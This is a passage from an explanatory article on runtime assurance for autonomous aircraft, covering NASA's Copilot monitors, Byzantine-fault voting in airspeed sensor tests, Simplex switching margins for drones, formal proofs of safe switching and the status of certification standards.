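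That omission could matter in flight if a faulty sensor supplies "not a number", the special value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is below a limit returns false. If one of the horizontal coordinates has this value, the separation monitor finds no horizontal violation and raises no alarm, however close the other aircraft is. The proof still holds, because the C code matches the specification. Engineers would need a separate check on the inputs, or an analysis like the ones Goodloe used in 2016.

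### Five airspeed sensors and a faulty processor

A correct program can still run on a faulty processor or receive data from a faulty sensor. Byzantine faults, in which one source appears to send different values to different receivers, are especially difficult because the receivers may misidentify each other as faulty. Goodloe and Pike describe a case before the 2008 launch of Space Shuttle mission STS-124, when a diode failed in a unit that passed sensor data to the shuttle's four main computers. The computers received different values and voted out two working computers, while the faulty unit stayed in place.

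Pike, Niller and Wegmann tested whether Copilot monitors could protect a system that had no protection of its own against such faults. They chose airspeed measurement as the test case. Aircraft commonly measure airspeed with pitot tubes, probes that sense air pressure, and investigators had linked these tubes to several accidents, including the loss of an Air France A330 in 2009. The team attached five tubes to the wings of an Edge 540 subscale aircraft and connected them to four processors, the smallest number that can tolerate one Byzantine processor. Sixteen times a second, each processor read its own tube and a fifth tube that all four shared. The team programmed one processor to send different random values to each of the others.

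In a simplified example of the voting, processors A, B, C and D exchange readings of the pressure in a shared tube, and D is faulty. D reports 40 to A and B but 70 to C. Each processor relays what it received, so A, B and C each have 40, 40 and 70 for D's reading, and the majority is 40. D may also relay the other processors' readings incorrectly. If B reports 51 and D relays it to A as 90, A still has 51 from B directly and 51 through C.

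The good processors now have the same four readings of the shared tube, say 50, 51, 52 and D's 40. They discard the lowest and highest and average the other two, which gives 50.5. Each then takes the median of this average and the four readings from the individual tubes. If those four readings are 49, 50, 51 and D's 90, the median is 50.5.

The team flew the aircraft with all tubes clear, then with a cap on one tube, then with tape over a second. In each case the three good processors produced similar, usable values. With a cap on one tube and tape over two more, only two good tubes remained, and the processors agreed on a wrong value. For example, if two readings are 50 and 51 and the other three are 5, 8 and 10, every good processor will calculate a median of 10.

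A median of five is guaranteed to be sound only if at most two inputs are bad. The flight with two blocked tubes may have exceeded that limit. If neither tube belonged to the faulty processor, three inputs were bad, and the result stayed usable only because the errors were not all in the same direction. Exchanging messages makes the processors agree on each sensor's reading, but it cannot compensate for too many bad sensors.

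The flights showed that Copilot could generate a fairly complicated voting system that ran on real hardware. Pike and colleagues found it difficult to match the monitor's schedule to the rest of the system, and the four processors depended on one master clock, whose failure could have stopped them all. In 2024 Goodloe and colleagues acknowledged that the early monitors were research, and that the team had never argued to flight-safety officials that the monitors reduced an identified hazard.

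### Keeping monitors and aircraft software apart

Running a monitor on a separate processor protects it from many faults in the system it watches, but adds weight and cost. Goodloe and Pike estimate that a full set of distributed monitors could need nearly as much hardware as the original system. Aircraft makers have been moving towards shared computers anyway, so Goodloe's team also studied how to run a monitor safely on the same processor.

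It used operating systems that follow ARINC 653, an avionics standard that divides a computer into partitions, each with its own memory and its own slots of processor time. The monitor runs in one partition and reads data from another through restricted channels. The monitor keeps running if the watched program leaks memory or crashes, and the watched program still gets its processor time if the monitor misses a deadline. This largely meets the functionality and schedulability conditions of 2010. Partitioning does not help if both partitions receive the same false data. It also does not help if the processor fails, which is why Goodloe still calls for duplicate hardware in the most critical systems.

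Partitions also don't prevent the monitors' responses from conflicting. A large system is likely to have many monitors, and one failure could set off several of them at once. Goodloe compares this to a cockpit where many alarms sound together and the pilot has to sort them out. An autonomous aircraft may have no pilot to do that. A geofence monitor might trigger a left turn just as a separation monitor triggers a right turn. This could happen even if each response were correct by its own specification and CopilotVerifier had verified the code of both monitors.

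Goodloe would like a theorem stating that monitors do not interfere with the system or with each other, and a framework that proves it for each aircraft. In 2016 the Copilot group had not yet developed such a general theory. Engineers therefore have to check the combinations of responses themselves, and the number of combinations grows quickly as monitors are added. With ten monitors, 45 pairs could react at the same time.

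## Restoring safety after a violation and winning approval

A Simplex design can keep an aircraft safe only if the monitor triggers the backup while it can still recover the aircraft. The backup also has to operate safely starting from any state in which it might take over. A certifier will want evidence of both before the aircraft enters service.

### Switching in time

Suppose a drone is flying straight towards a geofence at its top speed of 20 m/s. After it crosses the monitor's threshold, up to 0.5 seconds pass before the backup starts to brake at 4 m/s². The drone can travel 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so the threshold must be at least 60 metres before the geofence. A monitor that waited for the drone to cross the geofence would detect the violation too late to prevent it.

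If the drone could fly faster than 20 m/s, the untrusted controller might accelerate at 4 m/s² during the delay. The drone would then cover 10.5 metres, reach 22 m/s and need another 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 71 metres.

A generous margin triggers the switch earlier, which shrinks the area where the more capable controller can fly the aircraft. In a square field 200 metres across, a 60-metre margin on every side leaves that controller a central square 80 metres across, or 16 percent of the area. A 100-metre margin leaves it no space. Engineers can recover some of the space by making the threshold depend on speed, since a drone at a steady 10 m/s needs only 17.5 metres. But the monitor then needs a trustworthy speed measurement as well as a position.

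An unnecessary reaction can also be dangerous. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were trying to recover from a major upset on 12 May 1997. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which the display system's error detection treated as implausible. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments during the recovery.

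*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary NASA recommendations, suggests that engineers may tolerate more false alarms from a monitor when the hazard is more serious. This is sensible for a drone that can stop and hover, but it would have been a bad tradeoff on Flight 903, where the response to a false alarm took away something the pilots needed.

### Three problems Goodloe left open

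In 2016 Goodloe said that deciding what to do after a violation is one of the thorniest problems in the field and depends almost entirely on the application. A ground robot may be able to shut down safely, depending on its surroundings, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Switching from an adaptive controller to a conventional one may restore safety, but Goodloe says this depends on many factors.

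Goodloe calls the recovery "safe steering", and the challenge is to verify it from any viable state the aircraft could be in when the monitor detects a violation. Goodloe warns that in many fields, building an assured steering algorithm may be as hard as building the autonomous one. This is a serious difficulty for the whole approach, because Simplex saves effort only if the backup is easier to verify than the component it replaces. Braking before a geofence is probably easier to verify, but a drone that has to land away from its planned site needs a backup that can find clear ground, a perception task of the kind that nobody can yet specify.

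Some steering problems have solutions in service. Brat and Pai cite the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on military aircraft, which warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. The hazard it detects is precise, and it is fairly clear what a safe trajectory looks like.

Goodloe's second unsolved challenge is prediction. In the geofence example, simple arithmetic gives the last safe moment to switch. Predicting when an adaptive controller is about to lose stability is much harder, because stability depends on how the controller and the aircraft will behave together. Goodloe thought real-time reachability, which calculates during operation which states a system could enter within a short time, was promising, but considered the general problem very specific to each domain.

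The third is security. The fixed memory and predictable running time of Copilot's monitors rule out some common attacks, but an attacker could still exploit any sensor or unauthenticated message. False data that looks like a violation will trigger the steering even if the attacker has not taken over the monitor, and Goodloe points out that this can itself be a denial of service. For instance, someone might repeatedly force a delivery drone off its route by broadcasting the position of an aircraft that does not exist. A more cautious threshold would make this easier to do.

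### What a proof about the switch covers

Some of Goodloe's colleagues at Langley have since made progress on steering and prediction. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and others (2024) used the PVS proof assistant to prove a general rule for Simplex designs. They describe the aircraft as a hybrid program, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions such as switching controllers.

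The rule uses three conditions. S is the safety property. M is the condition under which the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge, and the monitor checks it at least every τ seconds. G describes the states from which the backup can keep the system safe. S then holds throughout every run if engineers can prove the following:

1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. Whatever the untrusted controller does between checks, S still holds afterwards, and so does M or G.
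3. From any state where G holds, the backup keeps S true however long it runs.

In the geofence example, S means the drone is inside the boundary, and G means it has at least its braking distance left. M requires 10 metres more than G, the most the drone can travel in half a second. If the drone satisfies M at one check, it will still satisfy G at the next, so the backup can always stop it in time.

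The proof needs limits on what the untrusted controller can make the aircraft do, such as a maximum speed or acceleration, but it doesn't depend on how the controller makes decisions, so the controller could be a neural network. Slagel and colleagues also found the proof useful for design. While working on a braking example, they discovered how often the monitor had to check the vehicle's state.

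In a second paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), the team applied the rule to three drone operations. In one, two drones approach head-on and the backup moves one of them sideways. If D is the required separation, V the maximum speed of each drone and A the sideways acceleration, the manoeuvre must begin when they are at least

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

apart. With D = 50 metres, V = 20 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, the drone takes five seconds to move 50 metres sideways. The two are closing at up to 40 m/s, so the manoeuvre must begin at 270 metres. But the model assumes that the other drone flies straight on. If it dodged to the same side, the gap would not open as calculated and the theorem would not apply. The two drones would need some way to agree on a passing side, like the shared ε in the separation criterion that Goodloe's team wrote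 in Copilot.

In another example, a fixed-wing drone has to stay inside a circular area, which is harder because it cannot stop. The untrusted controller may fly it inside an inner circle. If it enters the surrounding ring, a backup turns it to face the centre and flies it straight back. Slagel and colleagues make the ring as wide as the distance the drone can cover between checks plus twice its turning radius. At 20 m/s, with a turn rate of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second, the radius is 100 metres. With half a second between checks, the ring has to be 210 metres wide, compared with 60 metres for the drone that could brake.

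These theorems are about equations, and they do not establish that a real aircraft in a gust of wind turns as the equations predict, that its sensors give the right position, or that the backup's code carries out the modelled manoeuvre. Slagel and colleagues set aside the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry, and cite Goodloe's 2016 paper for them. Their rule makes safe steering and prediction specific properties to prove, at least where a few equations can describe the motion. It does not address false sensor data, so the security problem remains.

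### Rushby's case for evidence gathered in flight

Even with a good proof, developers still have to persuade a certifier. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International whose work Goodloe draws on, argues that some of the evidence for certification can come from the aircraft while it flies. Rushby divides certification into safety claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Standards like DO-178C spell out the evidence but leave the claims and the argument largely implicit. Rushby prefers an assurance case, which states all three.

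Ideally, an assurance case would include a theorem that the design meets requirement R if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Engineers prove the theorem before the aircraft enters service, and monitors check as many of the assumptions as they can during each flight. Rushby calls this "runtime certification" and admits that the name is provocative, but he does not propose to replace the usual work before deployment.

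Rushby also sees little point in checking critical software against its detailed requirements in flight, because developers test it so thoroughly that it nearly always meets them. Serious failures are more likely to come from the requirements themselves. For example, on 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used the one that seemed healthier. That computer gave the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. The backup systems did not start because they needed an indication that both computers had failed.

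A monitor that checked the computers against their own requirements would have missed this, since the requirements were at fault. Rushby instead suggests rules for the whole system, for example that the pumps should run at least once an hour or that the tanks feeding the engines should not fall below a minimum level.

Monitors cannot check every assumption. When the software on Malaysia Airlines Flight 124 restarted, it assumed that no more than one accelerometer was faulty. Rushby doubts that a monitor could have checked this directly, because it is not always possible to tell which components have failed. The certifier also has to decide before passengers board, when the monitor has not yet produced any evidence about their flight. At that point, the certifier can assess only whether the monitor will detect a violated assumption and whether the response will be safe. Rushby's approach therefore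 still depends on conventional evidence for the monitor and the backup.

### An alternative to conventional assurance, or an addition

Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, tried to measure how much work this approach would save. In a study for NASA, partly funded by the FAA, they planned the certification of an automatic landing function for an imaginary electric air taxi, once by conventional means and once with a monitor and a simpler backup. The conventional plan needed 880 software assurance activities and the other 848, a saving of less than 4 percent. When they raised the required level of confidence, the conventional plan needed 1,024 activities and the other 983.

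Peterson and colleagues expect a larger benefit when a company updates the advanced software, because it would not have to verify the monitor again. In one scenario, the number of activities fell by up to a factor of seven. But they counted activities, not hours, and say that working out the monitor's safety boundaries will take substantial effort that still needs study. Their backup also relies on a highly trained pilot, who takes over with less automation when the monitor rejects the automatic landing. An aircraft without a pilot would need a backup that does more, so the savings may not carry over.

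The main industry standard is ASTM International's F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which offers an alternative to assurance at design time. It divides the architecture into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which must all meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. The complex function does not need the usual DO-178C evidence and could even be a component from a car. ASTM developed the practice for drones, but it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft.

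Brat and Pai mostly agree with this standard, except that they say engineers who use runtime assurance must still assure the system under observation. Goodloe reviewed their recommendations, several of which restate challenges Goodloe set out in 2016, including the one about a backup that is safe from any viable state.

A simple calculation supports their caution. Suppose a learned controller forces a switch to the backup once every 1,000 hours, and each switch that goes wrong is catastrophic. To meet the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the monitor and backup may fail on only one switch in a million. A worse controller that forces a switch every ten hours would lower that limit to one in 100 million.

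But if a certifier takes Brat and Pai literally, runtime assurance no longer solves Goodloe's original problem, because a learned component would still need evidence that nobody knows how to produce. Brat and Pai acknowledge that machine learning raises assurance questions that runtime assurance has not answered. A workable compromise might be to ask for as much evidence about the component as engineers can provide and to give some credit for the monitor and backup.

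In the 2021 slides, Goodloe cautions that the benefit of redundant architectures generally cannot be quantified, so it is hard to say how much credit a backup controller should get. The calculation above needs the probability that the backup fails when the main controller has already failed. Testing the backup on ordinary flights will not provide that probability, because ice or a bad sensor could affect both controllers at once.

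### Where standards and regulators stand

ASTM's catalogue still listed F3269-21 as active in March 2026. In July 2026 ASTM added the *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026), which offers a common vocabulary for early discussions with a certifying authority. Neither document is an approval, and a company can use an ASTM standard to show compliance with FAA rules only if the FAA accepts the standard for that purpose.

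*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the revision that led to the 2021 version of the standard. One co-author was an FAA employee, but this does not commit the agency. In November 2026 the FAA accepted updated standards for small aeroplanes. *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) lists stall behaviour, structures and electrical systems among the subjects, but this is not evidence that the FAA has accepted F3269.

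In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency was moving towards AI requirements for particular domains. At the time, companies were in Cologne demonstrating AI systems for cockpits, safety and certification.

The standard most directly concerned with learned components is ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, which the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are developing jointly. They formed their committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) listed June 2026 as the target for publication, while the working group's page at EUROCAE listed 31 December 2026. Regulators would still need to accept the standard after publication.

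### How far Copilot has gone

Copilot's early monitors flew as research and did not count as protection against any identified hazard. NASA engineers later requested monitors for drone flights. NASA would treat these as critical flight software, and its software safety officials would have to review and approve them.

NASA grades software by class, with Class A the most demanding. According to Goodloe and colleagues, the monitors had to meet Class C criteria, while Copilot, which generates them, could be Class D. The lower class for Copilot is reasonable if each monitor it generates is checked, as CopilotVerifier does.

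To meet NASA's requirements, the team had to produce plans, requirements, design documents and a coding standard as well as proofs. It also limited students to exploratory work. Goodloe and colleagues say they could not have succeeded without a full-time development lead and a contractor for documentation.

Scott and colleagues list three kinds of evidence for the mode-change monitors that flew on Langley's drones: a proof that the generated code was correct, evidence that its use of time and memory was bounded, and evidence that it would not crash. The last two came from randomised tests, along with memory-measuring tools for the time and memory bounds.

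This evidence helped justify carrying the monitors on the drones. It supports the claim that the monitors would do no harm, but does not measure how much they reduced the risk of an accident. The monitors only gave warnings, so the flights did not test an automatic switch to a backup.

CopilotVerifier reasons through long logical formulas that an auditor cannot easily follow, so it can now attach a plain description to each statement it proves. Engineers can arrange these descriptions in a diagram that leads from a main claim, such as that the C code matches the specification, down to the individual proofs. Scott and colleagues say they are still working to make the evidence acceptable to auditors, and plan to improve the format with them. Goodloe and colleagues add that certification staff need a lot of education in formal verification.

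NASA's approval applies to its own flights. A Class C rating gives a monitor no standing with the FAA, which certifies civil aircraft under different rules. A company using a Copilot monitor to protect a learned controller could submit the same kinds of proofs and tests, but it would also have to identify the hazard the monitor addresses, show that the backup is safe whenever it might take over, and get the FAA to agree that this makes up for what nobody can verify about the controller.
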